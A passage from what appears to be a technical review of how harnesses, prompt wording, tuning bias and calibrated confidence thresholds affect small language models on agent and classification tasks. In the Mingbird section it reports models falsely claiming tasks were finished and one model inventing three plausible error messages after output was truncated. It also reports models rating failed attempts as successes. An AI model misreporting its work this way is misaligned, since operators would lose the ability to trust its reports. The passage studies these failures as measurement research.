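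Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 43.1% of the time in the vanillux2agent harness and 25.0% in OpenHands. Tmax-9B, the fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, did worst in terminus-2, where GLM-5.2 did best, so the gap between them ranges from 18 to 37 points depending on the harness. Terminus-2 makes the model send keystrokes to a live terminal and write its commands in a complicated format that Suvarna and colleagues think small models find hard to follow. Tmax-9B beats Qwen3.5-9B by 7 points in terminus-2 and by 24.5 in OpenHands, so the apparent benefit of fine-tuning also depends on the harness.

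A trial therefore measures a model together with its harness. An operator who has already chosen a harness should test every candidate model in it. If the choice is still open, comparing each model's score in the harness that suits it best is fairer. Here those scores are 57.7% for Tmax-9B and 84.2% for GLM-5.2.

### Failures that a harness can repair

*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of how much a harness can help a small model. Wang and Huang built Mingbird, an open-source harness for models with one to nine billion parameters, and compared it with three existing harnesses on 18 tasks, such as cleaning data or fixing a bug, that require the model to produce finished files.

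The smallest model was Gemma 4 E2B, with about 2 billion parameters at four bits each. In the three rival harnesses, it scored zero in 31 of 54 runs, and 53 runs stopped within two minutes, although the time limit was at least 90 minutes. The model mostly stopped early instead of working on the task and getting it wrong. On a scale of 0 to 1, its mean score was 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in goose, the best of the rivals. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were closer, at 0.876 against 0.801, and the difference could be chance.

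Wang and Huang wrote both the tasks and the Mingbird harness, and they describe the competing harnesses as designed around large hosted models. The comparison at 2 billion parameters is therefore better evidence that an unsuitable harness can severely impair a small model's performance than that Mingbird is the best choice.

Mingbird's main remedy is to check the model's work when it claims to have finished. The harness checks whether the model has done any work, whether the tests in the folder pass, whether the model's summary matches the files, and whether it has completed its plan. If a check fails, the harness rejects the claim and sends the model instructions for the next step. The harness rejected at least one claim in 40 of 72 runs across four model sizes, and 20 of those 40 runs later produced a complete set of files.

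Wang and Huang tested these checks on 18 other tasks that they had not used in the design, running Gemma 4 E2B three times on each task in each setting. The mean score was 0.861 with all six completion measures on and 0.710 with five of them off, a difference of 0.152 after rounding (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). They also gave every harness an instruction to re-read the task, verify every required file and continue if anything was missing, but this did not close the other harnesses' gap to Mingbird. For a model this small, it seems safer to have a program check the work than to ask the model to do so.

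Wang and Huang then tested other parts of the harness separately on ten specially written tasks, again with the 2-billion-parameter model. None detectably raised the score. For example, a note telling the model that it was running on Windows reduced invalid commands from 1.00 to 0.33 per run but did not raise the score. Without the note, the harness gave the same information after the first failed command, and the model usually recovered.

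Another feature, which shortens long command output to save space in the model's input, lowered the mean score on one task from 1.00 to 0.35. Mingbird keeps only the last 2,500 characters of the output and advises the model to save the full output to a file. In this task, three error messages were about 4,600 characters from the end, so they were cut. The model didn't save the full output and instead made up three plausible messages.

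Before judging a change by its scores, the operator should confirm in the logs that it took effect. In one comparison, the mean score was 0.29 with a feature that passes subtasks to other agents and 0.69 without it. But the logs showed that the feature had never run, so the difference came from chance variation between two sets of three runs. Wang and Huang also found that a switch meant to turn off Mingbird's loop detection disabled only one part of it. A tester who relied on the switch would have compared two nearly identical setups and might have concluded that loop detection was useless.

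### The wording of a prompt and the reading of an answer

A small change in wording can change a small model's score substantially. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited 15 open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, all unquantised and mostly from 2024 and 2025. They tested each model on 500 examples from each of five benchmarks, wording the prompt in five ways. They analysed the effect of wording only for the ten instruction-tuned models and four of the five prompts.

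In the benchmark most like the sorting call in the heater example, models identify the topic of a news article. Every model's accuracy on this benchmark varied by at least 23.6 percentage points between its best and worst prompt wording. On a test that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the accuracy of the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini varied by 8.4 points and that of the 7.2-billion-parameter Mistral-7B by 50. Larger models did not reliably vary less, as the correlation between size and variation ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the benchmarks and was never significant.

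Some of this variation probably comes from the scoring. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 varied by 91.6 points on the film reviews, so with at least one wording it got no more than 8.4% right, while guessing would get about half. A score so far below chance suggests that the scorer could not read the answers. This model reasons at length before it answers, and the test allowed only 32 tokens for most replies.

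The audit shows the problem on four-option school science questions. Five models averaged between 70.5% and 89.7% with prompts that asked for an immediate answer. When the prompt told them to think step by step first, their scores fell to between 9.8% and 19.8%, all below the 25% expected from guessing. The scorer looked for the answer at the start of the reply, but the replies now began with words like "Let" or "Looking".

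Karmakar and Chatterjee rescored the same replies in two ways. Searching for phrases such as "Final answer: B" raised the average from 14.2% back to 75.5%. Adding the words "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and forcing the model to choose one letter raised it to 80.8%, slightly above the 79.6% average for the other prompts. The search worked less well for Qwen-2.5-7B, which sometimes repeated a letter until it reached the token limit.

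The loop changes one thing at a time, but a prompt and its parser count as one thing because a new prompt can make the old parser useless.

A required output format can also make a model fail at work it could otherwise do. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) had open models write programs to prepare data from a long-running British survey. Gemma 4 E4B failed all three attempts at each of the 20 tasks. The logs showed that it could not reliably produce the reply format that the SmolAgents harness required. Nixon and colleagues do not attribute the failures to poor coding. The same model had done as well as the 26-billion-parameter Gemma at writing code for the home-automation system, where it only had to return the code.

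The amount of detail in the instructions also matters. Nixon and colleagues normally explained how to derive each variable, but they also tried brief prompts that named only the variables and their categories. With the detailed prompts, 79.3% of the variables that GPT-OSS-20B (21 billion parameters) produced were correct. With the brief prompts, 63.1% were correct, the best result of any model with those prompts. Much of the drop came from differences in how missing answers were coded, which the brief prompts did not specify.

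### Fixes that help one model and not another

In the AgentFloor tests, the extra line about the submission tool helped only one of five models, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3. Karmakar and Chatterjee also tried a prompt that divided the work into planning, carrying out the plan, and submitting the result, but all four models they tested with it performed worse.

| Model | Change in pass rate with the three-phase prompt |
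|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | −14 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | −33 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | −5 points |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | −6 points |

The prompt told the models not to call any tools during the planning phase. Ministral 3 followed this instruction, then wrote its answer as ordinary text and never started the second phase.

Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its thinking before it acts, helped two smaller Qwen3 models but hurt a larger one on tasks where one tool's output feeds into another. Turning it off lowered the pass rate of Qwen3 8B by 9 points and of Qwen3 14B by 12, but raised that of Qwen3 32B by 12. Karmakar and Chatterjee think that the smaller models need the reasoning to work out the chain of calls, while the largest can do so without it and uses up its output limit when reasoning is on. They base this explanation on reading the logs, and the figures come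 from only five tasks. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B took about 90 seconds per passed task across the whole benchmark, so the setting can affect speed even where it hardly changes accuracy.

There is less evidence on temperature. Testers often set it to 0 to make results more repeatable. Nixon and colleagues used 0.8 because they noticed that at lower settings the agent often stayed stuck on the first bugs in its own code. They report this as an observation, without scores for the lower settings. This is plausible because a model that always picks its most likely next word may keep proposing the same failed repair. An operator whose logs show such loops could try a higher temperature, but it would do little for a call that picks one of four labels.

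None of these studies isolates the effect of quantisation by testing the same model at two levels of precision. Wang and Huang repeated their comparison with Qwen3.5 2B at eight bits per parameter, and the Mingbird harness again scored highest, at 0.779 against 0.239 for the next best. But their first model, Gemma 4 E2B, ran at four bits and belongs to a different family, so they draw conclusions only about how the harnesses rank. Operators should treat each quantised version as a separate candidate and test the exact file they will deploy.

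### Adapting instructions written for a large model

Many agent systems already contain long instructions written for a large model, and a smaller or weaker model may read them differently. The team behind the science gateway had written its instructions with Claude and wanted free open-weight models, most with well over 10 billion parameters, to follow them. When several models failed in the same way, a developer and Claude read the logs together, found the instruction that the models had misread or never reached, and rewrote it. They then tested the new version on the same tasks.

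Thareja and colleagues describe five changes from this process. In each case, the old instructions were ambiguous or contained a step that a model could skip. Some models had reported that the work was complete without writing a required test script, so the team added a list of the files to deliver. Others had used the placeholder "<name>" in file paths, so the team now defines it where it first appears.

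The clearest case also concerned file paths. The instructions gave the project's destination as an absolute path, but the tool for writing files expected a path relative to the current workspace. After the team specified the form the tool needed, qwen3.5-122b put its project in the right place in three of four trials, up from none of four. This difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.14), but the mismatch between the instruction and the tool explains the failure, which strengthens the case for the fix.

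The effect again depended on the model. Thareja and colleagues report that the same change helped one model substantially, another partly and a third not at all. They measured the changes only on individual models during preliminary runs, so we can't tell from the results how much the five changes helped overall. The results also provide little evidence about models below 10 billion parameters. But removing an ambiguity is easy to try, and an operator moving a call to a small model can look for ambiguities before running any trials.

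### Why the best of ten setups looks better than it is

Suppose an operator tries ten setups, each on its own 50 cases, and every setup has a true success rate of 70%. Choosing among them cannot improve the system, but their scores will differ by luck, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or 6.5 percentage points. The operator will naturally pick the setup with the highest score, which will be 79.7% on average and has a 56% chance of being at least 80%.

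For *m* equally good setups with a true success rate *p*, each tried on *n* cases, the expected best score is roughly

*p* + *c*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *c* is 0.56 for two setups, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. With 200 cases per setup instead of 50, the best of ten would still average about 75%. Running all ten on the same cases reduces the problem, because an easy set of cases raises every score together. If half of the variance were common to all the setups, the best score with 50 cases would average about 77%.

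It is still sensible to choose the highest-scoring setup, because the setups in a real test will probably differ in quality and the winner is more likely than the others to be good. But its score is partly due to the luck that helped it win. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it assumes the operator picked the setup before seeing the results.

Held-out cases remove the bias because luck on the tuning cases doesn't carry over to new ones. In this example, the winner's score on 50 new cases would average 70%, the same as any other setup's. A single check is still imprecise. If the winner passed 35 of the 50, its 95% Wilson interval would run from 56% to 81%.

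The check is also unbiased only if the operator accepts the result. If the operator adjusts the prompt after a disappointing score and runs the held-out cases again, those cases become tuning cases, and the next unbiased check needs new ones.

Published results can contain the same bias. Nixon and colleagues say they tried to optimise their prompts for performance, could not test all the alternatives, and might have got different results with other choices. In AgentFloor, Karmakar and Chatterjee plot the four largest effects from their experiments with prompts and settings. A jump from 0/5 passes to 5/5 is unlikely to be luck, but differences of 9 or 12 points in reasoning mode could well shrink if the experiment were repeated.

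### When test cases resemble training cases

Held-out cases can resemble what the model has already seen, even when they are new to the operator. This happens most easily after fine-tuning. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues trained OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model from 2022, on 187,542 examples from the tool-use collection ToolBench, then tested it on 1,100 ToolBench requests. It passed 77.55%, compared with 26.00% for ChatGPT, and they conclude that targeted training can overcome the usual limits of size.

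The model passed 79.0% of the test requests for tools it had not seen in training. But the test requests came from the same collection as the training examples and called for the same layout of thought, action and input. The grader, a version of ChatGPT, judged the written solutions and didn't need to run the calls. Jhandi and colleagues concede that the model's performance with other tools is uncertain because the test is so closely tied to the training data. The score shows that a very small model can learn one benchmark's conventions, which is useful if the operator's own calls follow them.

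An operator who fine-tunes on logged calls can avoid this problem by setting the held-out cases aside before training. Similar cases, such as heater requests that differ only in the temperature, should all go in either the training set or the held-out set. For the home-automation system, the most convincing test would use cases from a building whose devices and requests the model had never seen.

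## Calibrating confidence and deciding when to hand work over

Gemma 4 E4B sorted 33 of the 36 home-automation requests correctly. A better prompt might fix some of the other three, but every small model gets some cases wrong, even after careful tuning. If wrong answers came with low confidence scores, the system could send those cases to a larger model or a person and use the small model's answers for the rest. The hand-off threshold is the confidence score below which the system hands a case over, and coverage is the share of cases left to the small model.

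The threshold is useful only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. The operator also needs to know the expected error rate among the cases the small model keeps.

### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to prompt the model for an answer and a number from 0 to 100. This adds a few tokens and works with any model that returns text, but small models nearly always give a high number. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers to each of many mathematics questions from Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Gemma 4 E2B (8, 7 and about 2 billion parameters). Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and the scores for wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as the scores for right ones.

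Models sometimes fail to give a readable confidence score. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit of prompt wording, Mistral-7B gave a readable score for only 0.2% of the film reviews with one wording. If an operator averaged the readable scores, the result would cover only one review in 500.

Token probabilities are a second source of confidence scores. A model assigns a probability to every possible token before it writes one, and many programs for running local models can report these probabilities. For a sorting call, the probability of the chosen label can serve as the confidence. Suppose the model gives 6% to label A, 2% to label B, and the remaining 92% to ordinary words such as "The". Label A's raw probability is 6%, but dividing it by the 8% total for the valid labels gives 75%. Researchers use the same name for both figures.

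The operator can also run the same case several times at a temperature above 0 and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures the disagreement, counting answers that differ only in wording as the same. If *qᵢ* is the share of samples giving answer *i*, the entropy is −Σ *qᵢ* log₂ *qᵢ*. Five identical answers give 0 bits, and the answers D, A, B, D and C give 1.92 bits. Running every case several times reduces the savings from using a small model.

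These scores are available only with the answer or after it. For a task with many steps, a model can instead estimate its chance of success from the task description alone. Before anything goes wrong, the system can then hand over a task that the model is likely to fail.

### Measuring whether the score is any good

Suppose a model handles ten sorting requests. It gives a confidence of 90% on five and gets four right. It gives 60% on the other five and gets two right.

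The expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy. The tester groups the answers by confidence, usually into ten equal ranges, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) × |accuracy*_b* − confidence*_b*|.

Here that is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15.

The Brier score is the average of (*c* − *z*)², where *c* is the confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25. The score in the example is 0.225.

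AUROC measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has six right and four wrong answers, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. A confidence score that carries no information about correctness has an AUROC of 0.5.

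| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as stated | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Corrected to 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

A model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but that score doesn't show which cases to keep and which to hand over. The last row is an example of this problem, which Wang and colleagues also warn about.

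The ECE also depends on how the tester calculates token confidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed it from raw and from normalised probabilities for five of the models in their audit (unquantised, 3 to 7.6 billion parameters). The two results differed by 0.149 on average. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B on the film reviews, where the same outputs had an ECE of 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones. They recommend the normalised version, which suits a call site where the harness accepts only valid labels.

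### What rescaling can and cannot do

Rescaling replaces each confidence with a corrected one, using a formula fitted to a calibration set of cases whose right answers the operator knows. The usual formulas work with the logit of the confidence *c*, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a logit back into a probability.

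Temperature scaling: *ĉ* = *σ*(logit(*c*)/*T*)

Platt scaling: *ĉ* = *σ*(*a* × logit(*c*) + *b*)

The *T* here is separate from the model's sampling temperature. A stated confidence of 90% has a logit of 2.20. Dividing by *T* = 2 gives 1.10, or 75%. Platt scaling with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1.5 changes the original logit to −0.40, or 40%.

Neither formula can improve the ranking, for a simple reason.

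1. As long as *T* and *a* are positive, a higher raw confidence always becomes a higher corrected one.
2. If one answer scored above another before, it still does afterwards. AUROC depends only on such comparisons, so it stays the same.
3. Any threshold on the new scale keeps exactly the cases that some threshold on the old scale would have kept. Every combination of coverage and error rate that the operator can reach after rescaling was therefore available before.

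The argument applies to one formula used on one set of cases. Fitting a separate formula at each call site can change how a sorting case ranks against a planning case, which matters if both share a limited number of large-model calls.

Temperature scaling also works poorly when a model is very overconfident. If every stated confidence is above 50%, every logit is positive and stays positive when divided by a positive *T*, so every corrected confidence is still above 50%. If the model is right less than half the time, its average confidence therefore exceeds its accuracy by more than 50% minus the accuracy. The ECE is at least as large as this overall gap, because gaps in the separate groups count as positive whatever their sign and can't cancel. A model with 22.4% accuracy would keep an ECE above 0.276 whatever the value of *T*. Platt scaling avoids this limit because *b* can make the logit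 negative.

### Eleven models on quiz questions

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) contains both proofs and the most complete test of these methods on small models. Shen tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5 in five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, three Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion, and Gemma 3 in sizes of 1, 4 and 12 billion. All ran in their default quantised form on a laptop with 32 GB of memory.

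Each model answered multiple-choice questions and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. Shen used 200 questions from each set for calibration, leaving 1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA for testing.

Before running the models, Shen found that the right answer came first in all 817 TruthfulQA questions, so a model that always chose "A" would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, the same strategy scored 24.8%. Operators who write their own multiple-choice cases can easily make the same mistake.

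The table shows eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set. Certified coverage is the share of test questions that the model may keep under a 20% error limit.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE, raw | ECE after Platt scaling | AUROC | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Science | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.52 | none |
| Gemma 3 4B | Science | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.031 | 0.54 | none |
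| Qwen2.5 7B | Science | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.58 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Misconceptions | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.030 | 0.58 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Misconceptions | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.067 | 0.52 | none |
| Gemma 3 12B | Science | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.51 | none |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Science | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.66 | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Misconceptions | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.63 | 43.6% |

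Platt scaling lowered the ECE in 21 of the 22 combinations, to about 0.02 at best. The exception was Qwen2.5 14B on science questions, which was already well calibrated. Temperature scaling reached its limit in eight combinations. For example, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which was 22.4% accurate on TruthfulQA, had an ECE of 0.283 at the best temperature and 0.060 with Platt scaling. Shen writes that all eight came within one percentage point of the predicted floor, but in the published figures only five are that close, and the other three are 1.5 to 3.0 points above it. This doesn't affect the proof, which only establishes that the error cannot fall below the floor.

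In six combinations, however, temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than Platt scaling. Shen also tried isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps instead of a curve. Its ECE was similar, but it merged an average of 20.2 distinct confidence values into 5.3, which leaves the operator fewer thresholds to choose from.

A confidence score can have a low ECE and still be useless. Platt scaling cut Gemma 3 1B's ECE on science questions from 0.687 to 0.030, but the model's accuracy was no better than guessing and its AUROC was 0.52. The scaled score was in effect about 25% for every question, which roughly matched the model's accuracy but gave the system no way to choose which questions to hand over.

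The ranking was weak even for the best models, with AUROCs of at most 0.66. Larger models had lower raw calibration errors, but only because their accuracy was higher and so closer to their stated confidence. The median stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% at every size.

### Certifying an error limit

Suppose the operator will accept wrong answers in at most 20% of the cases that the small model keeps. Even if a threshold gives an error rate below 20% on the calibration set, the true rate may be above 20%. Shen's certificate works as follows.

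1. For a given threshold, count the calibration cases at or above it (*n*) and the wrong answers among them (*k*).
2. Calculate the 95% upper bound on the true error rate from *n* and *k*, as for any other run of trials.
3. Accept the threshold only if this bound is no higher than 20%.

The operator will usually try many thresholds and pick the one that keeps the most cases. Each additional threshold raises the chance that one passes by luck, so Shen divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 100 retained cases and no errors, the bound is 3.0% for one threshold chosen in advance and 1 − 0.0025^(1/100), or 5.8%, for the best of 20. The operator can avoid this increase by choosing the threshold on one set of cases and certifying it on another, though each set is then smaller.

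Only three of the 22 combinations received a certificate at the 20% limit, and none received one at a 10% limit. Only one of the three, Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, used a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The three certified combinations had error rates of 8.1%, 10.8% and 14.2% on the test questions.

The main obstacle at the 10% limit was the small calibration set. With 20 candidate thresholds, a threshold that keeps all 200 questions passes the 20% limit only if the model got at most 24 wrong. To pass the 10% limit, the model could get at most eight wrong, an error rate of 4%, but the best model in the study had an error rate of 8.2%. A stricter threshold could have passed by removing most of the errors, but the ranking was too weak for that. An operator who needs a 10% limit will probably need many more calibration cases or a more accurate model.

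Results near the limit also depend on luck. Gemma 3 12B got more science questions right than Qwen2.5 7B, but only Qwen received a certificate. A model with a true error rate of about 11% or 12% would get 22 to 24 of the 200 calibration questions wrong on average, so one or two questions can change the result.

In two of the three certified combinations, the threshold made little difference. Qwen2.5 14B kept 99.8% of the science questions because it was accurate enough on nearly all of them. Qwen2.5 7B handed over 6.7% of them, which lowered its error rate from 12.1% to 10.8%. The threshold made a large difference only on TruthfulQA, where Qwen2.5 14B handed over more than half the questions and cut its error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%.

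### Moving a threshold to another task

A certificate assumes that the cases in use come from the same source as the calibration cases. Shen broke this assumption by taking thresholds that had met the 20% error limit on science questions and applying them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B answered 95.9% of the questions itself and got about half of those wrong. Gemma 3 4B handed over 86% of the questions and still got half of the rest wrong.

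Shen then applied temperature scaling separately for each set of questions. This nearly fixed the problem for Gemma 3 12B, whose error rate fell from 32.6% to 20.9% as it handed over about two-thirds of the questions. It made no difference for Llama 3.1 8B, whose scores hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Scaling for a new task also requires labelled cases from that task, which an operator can instead use to choose a new threshold.

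A correction for one model doesn't carry over to another either. In the 14 combinations of model and question set where temperature scaling could work, using a single temperature for all of them left an average ECE of 0.157, and using one per question set left 0.155. Fitting a separate temperature for each combination reduced it to 0.072. The operator of a home-automation system with five call sites would therefore need five calibration sets, and would have to refit the temperatures after changing the model.

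All these results come from multiple-choice questions. Sorting requests is a similar task, but writing code or carrying out a series of actions is not.

### Forecasting and recognising success on agent tasks

Suvarna and colleagues asked the three models they had run on command-line tasks to forecast their chance of success on agent tasks before starting. Each model saw only the task description and gave five estimates, which the researchers averaged and compared with the model's success rate over repeated attempts. The last column of the table, calculated from the success rates, gives the Brier score each model would get if its forecast for every task were its average success rate.

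| Model | Success rate, 100 easier tasks | Forecasts too high by | Brier score of the forecasts | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| GLM-5.2 (744B, 8-bit) | 72.8% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Qwen3.5-9B predicted it would succeed about 80% of the time but succeeded only 42% of the time. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, all three models predicted lower success rates, but their actual success rates fell further, so the gaps between predicted and actual success grew to 41, 24 and 15 points.

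The constant forecast did better than the models' own forecasts in all three cases. An operator who has run the sandbox trials already knows the average success rate, so they have a better forecast than the model's. Subtracting each model's average excess from its forecasts would bring the Brier scores to about 0.26, 0.25 and 0.19, roughly level with the constants. The two small models' forecasts therefore seem to contain little information about which tasks the models will solve. A more flexible correction might extract somewhat more, but Suvarna and colleagues don't report how well the forecasts rank the tasks.

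A system could also wait until a task is finished and hand it over if the result looks wrong. To test how well models identify successful attempts, Suvarna and colleagues gave each model the logs of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task. The model scored every attempt from 0 to 1, and the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring attempt had succeeded.

| Who picks the attempt | Success rate, 100 easier tasks | Success rate, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
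|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% |

On the easier tasks, the small models' choices achieved 28% and 31% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one, compared with 53% for GLM-5.2. The gap was larger for GLM-5.2's own attempts, at about 31% for the small models and 74% for GLM-5.2. On one Terminal-Bench 2.1 task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, but only one of the 32 had succeeded.

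A small model can still improve its results by choosing among its own attempts. Qwen3.5-9B gained 12 points this way on the easier tasks, with most of the benefit coming from the first eight attempts. Using the large model, GLM-5.2, only as a judge makes less sense, because it solved 72.8% of the easier tasks in a single attempt of its own but only 64.6% when picking from 32 attempts by the small model.

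The models couldn't run any tests and judged only from the text of the logs, which Suvarna and colleagues shortened when they were too long. A judge that could inspect the finished files might do better, but the researchers leave this for later work.

### Does the score beat a random hand-off?

If a system hands half its cases to a better model at random, it will get about half of the possible improvement. A confidence score is useful only if it does better than this with the same number of hand-offs, and not all studies make that comparison.

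Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, used disagreement among five sampled answers to decide when models of 0.36 to 1 billion parameters should hand over multiple-choice and yes/no questions. The models were unquantised and ran on a consumer computer. When SmolLM2-360M could hand questions to Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), its accuracy rose by an average of 26 points over five benchmarks. The most striking result was on ARC-Challenge, where accuracy rose from 15% to 65%. The average gain was only 3 points when it could hand questions only to a 1.7-billion-parameter model from its own family.

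These figures show mainly that Phi-3.5-mini is a much better model. Mudgal reports neither Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy when it answers every question nor the result of a random hand-off. On one benchmark, the system handed over 80% of the questions. The samples also had only 20 to 50 questions per benchmark. SmolLM2-360M's own accuracy on one benchmark was 70% in one experiment and 40% in another, although the model had not changed.

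Disagreement between samples also fails to catch errors when a model is consistently wrong. Gemma 3 1B gave the same answer in nearly every sample, so it almost never handed questions over, and the method lowered its average accuracy by 3 points. The five samples and the second model together used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer.

Mudgal concludes that token probabilities are useless at this model size, because token entropy was close to zero in 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and benchmark. But in one example with zero token entropy, five samples gave four different answers. If a model gives its answer a probability above 99.9%, five samples from the same prompt will almost always be identical. The model probably produced the samples under different conditions from the baseline answers, since the samples seem to have been far longer.

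Other evidence also suggests that token probabilities can help. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) paired models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with models of 3 to 4 billion from the same family (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2), all unquantised. Their confidence score was the gap between the normalised probabilities of the two most likely options. They compared handing over the half of the cases with the smallest gaps to handing over a random half.

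| Task | AUROC for finding errors that the larger model corrects | Gain over a random hand-off |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting texts by topic | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 points |
| Reading comprehension | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 points |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 points |

Hossen and colleagues use AUROC slightly differently here, to measure how well low confidence identifies cases where the small model is wrong and the larger one is right, because a hand-off helps only in those cases. Low confidence identified them best when the task was sorting texts, which is the task most like an agent's sorting call. Qwen3 1.7B alone sorted 75.3% of texts correctly, and Qwen3 4B sorted 84.3%. Handing half the cases to the larger model raised accuracy to 83.2%, which is most of the gain from using it for every case.

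On the knowledge questions, the confidence score was useless for deciding which cases to hand over. The small models got 63% to 86% wrong even among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence. Choosing the cases perfectly would have raised accuracy to between 33% and 36%, compared with 20% to 25% when choosing by confidence, so the larger models could have corrected many of the errors.

Hossen and colleagues ran every task in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and found that using one threshold for all four led to a larger share of cases being handed over in some languages than in others. When half of all cases were handed over, the highest and lowest shares differed by up to 30.3 percentage points. English usually had the smallest share, and its accuracy averaged 1.4 points lower than when all four languages had equal shares. Equalizing the shares barely reduced overall accuracy. An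 uneven split may be justified, since the small model may need more help in Bangla, but an operator with users in several languages should check the error rate in each.

Handing half the cases to the larger model cut the time by only 0.9% to 32.3% compared with using the larger model alone, because the small model still had to read every case and the system tended to hand over the longer ones. Handing over a quarter cut the time by 27.5% to 58.2%.

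### Handing over single steps and business decisions

The small model can also hand over a single step of a task to a larger model and then continue. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested this in text-based simulations of household chores and mazes. When the small model's token probabilities for an action were too low, the large model chose the action for that step instead. The small models had 70 billion parameters or more, so the paper's numbers don't apply to models that run on a laptop.

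Qwen3-80B alone completed 68.3% of the household chores, and GPT-5.2 alone completed 78.3%. When the system used the best of the three uncertainty measures to choose which steps to hand to GPT-5.2, the pair completed 80.8%. Piatrashyn and colleagues say that sending about 15% of decisions to the large model was enough to match its performance. But when the system chose the steps at random, the pair completed 77.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from letting GPT-5.2 take an occasional step, perhaps because this gets the agent out of a loop, and using the uncertainty measure to choose the steps added 3.8 points.

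They chose the threshold from runs in which the small model worked alone. They note that once the large model intervenes, the agent reaches different situations and its later confidence scores change, so the number of hand-offs differs from what the operator planned. The difference was small in their tests, and the operator can remove it by calibrating on runs with the hand-off switched on.

*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) tested hand-offs to people on 1,512 decisions in simulated negotiations, using a sales assistant that decides whether to commit to a price quote and whether to involve a manager. The assistant ran on a Mac mini with two models, both above the usual size limit for small models and both at four bits per parameter. One is a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion per token. The other has 27 billion parameters and gives a second opinion.

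Fixed pricing rules sent 42.5% of the decisions to a manager regardless of the models' output. The assistant passed another 19.5% to the salesperson because its confidence was too low, and settled the remaining 38.0% automatically. In 53 of these automatic decisions, it sent the case to the manager, so only about 34.5% of all decisions needed no human involvement.

For the decision to commit, confidence from token probabilities had an ECE of 0.016 without any correction. Confidence that the same model stated in words had an ECE of 0.125 and was worse at ranking errors. Liu and Du set the thresholds at the lowest values that kept the error rate on a validation set to 10% or less. On the test set, 10.6% of the automatic decisions were wrong. A slight overshoot like this can easily happen without a safety margin such as the one Shen used.

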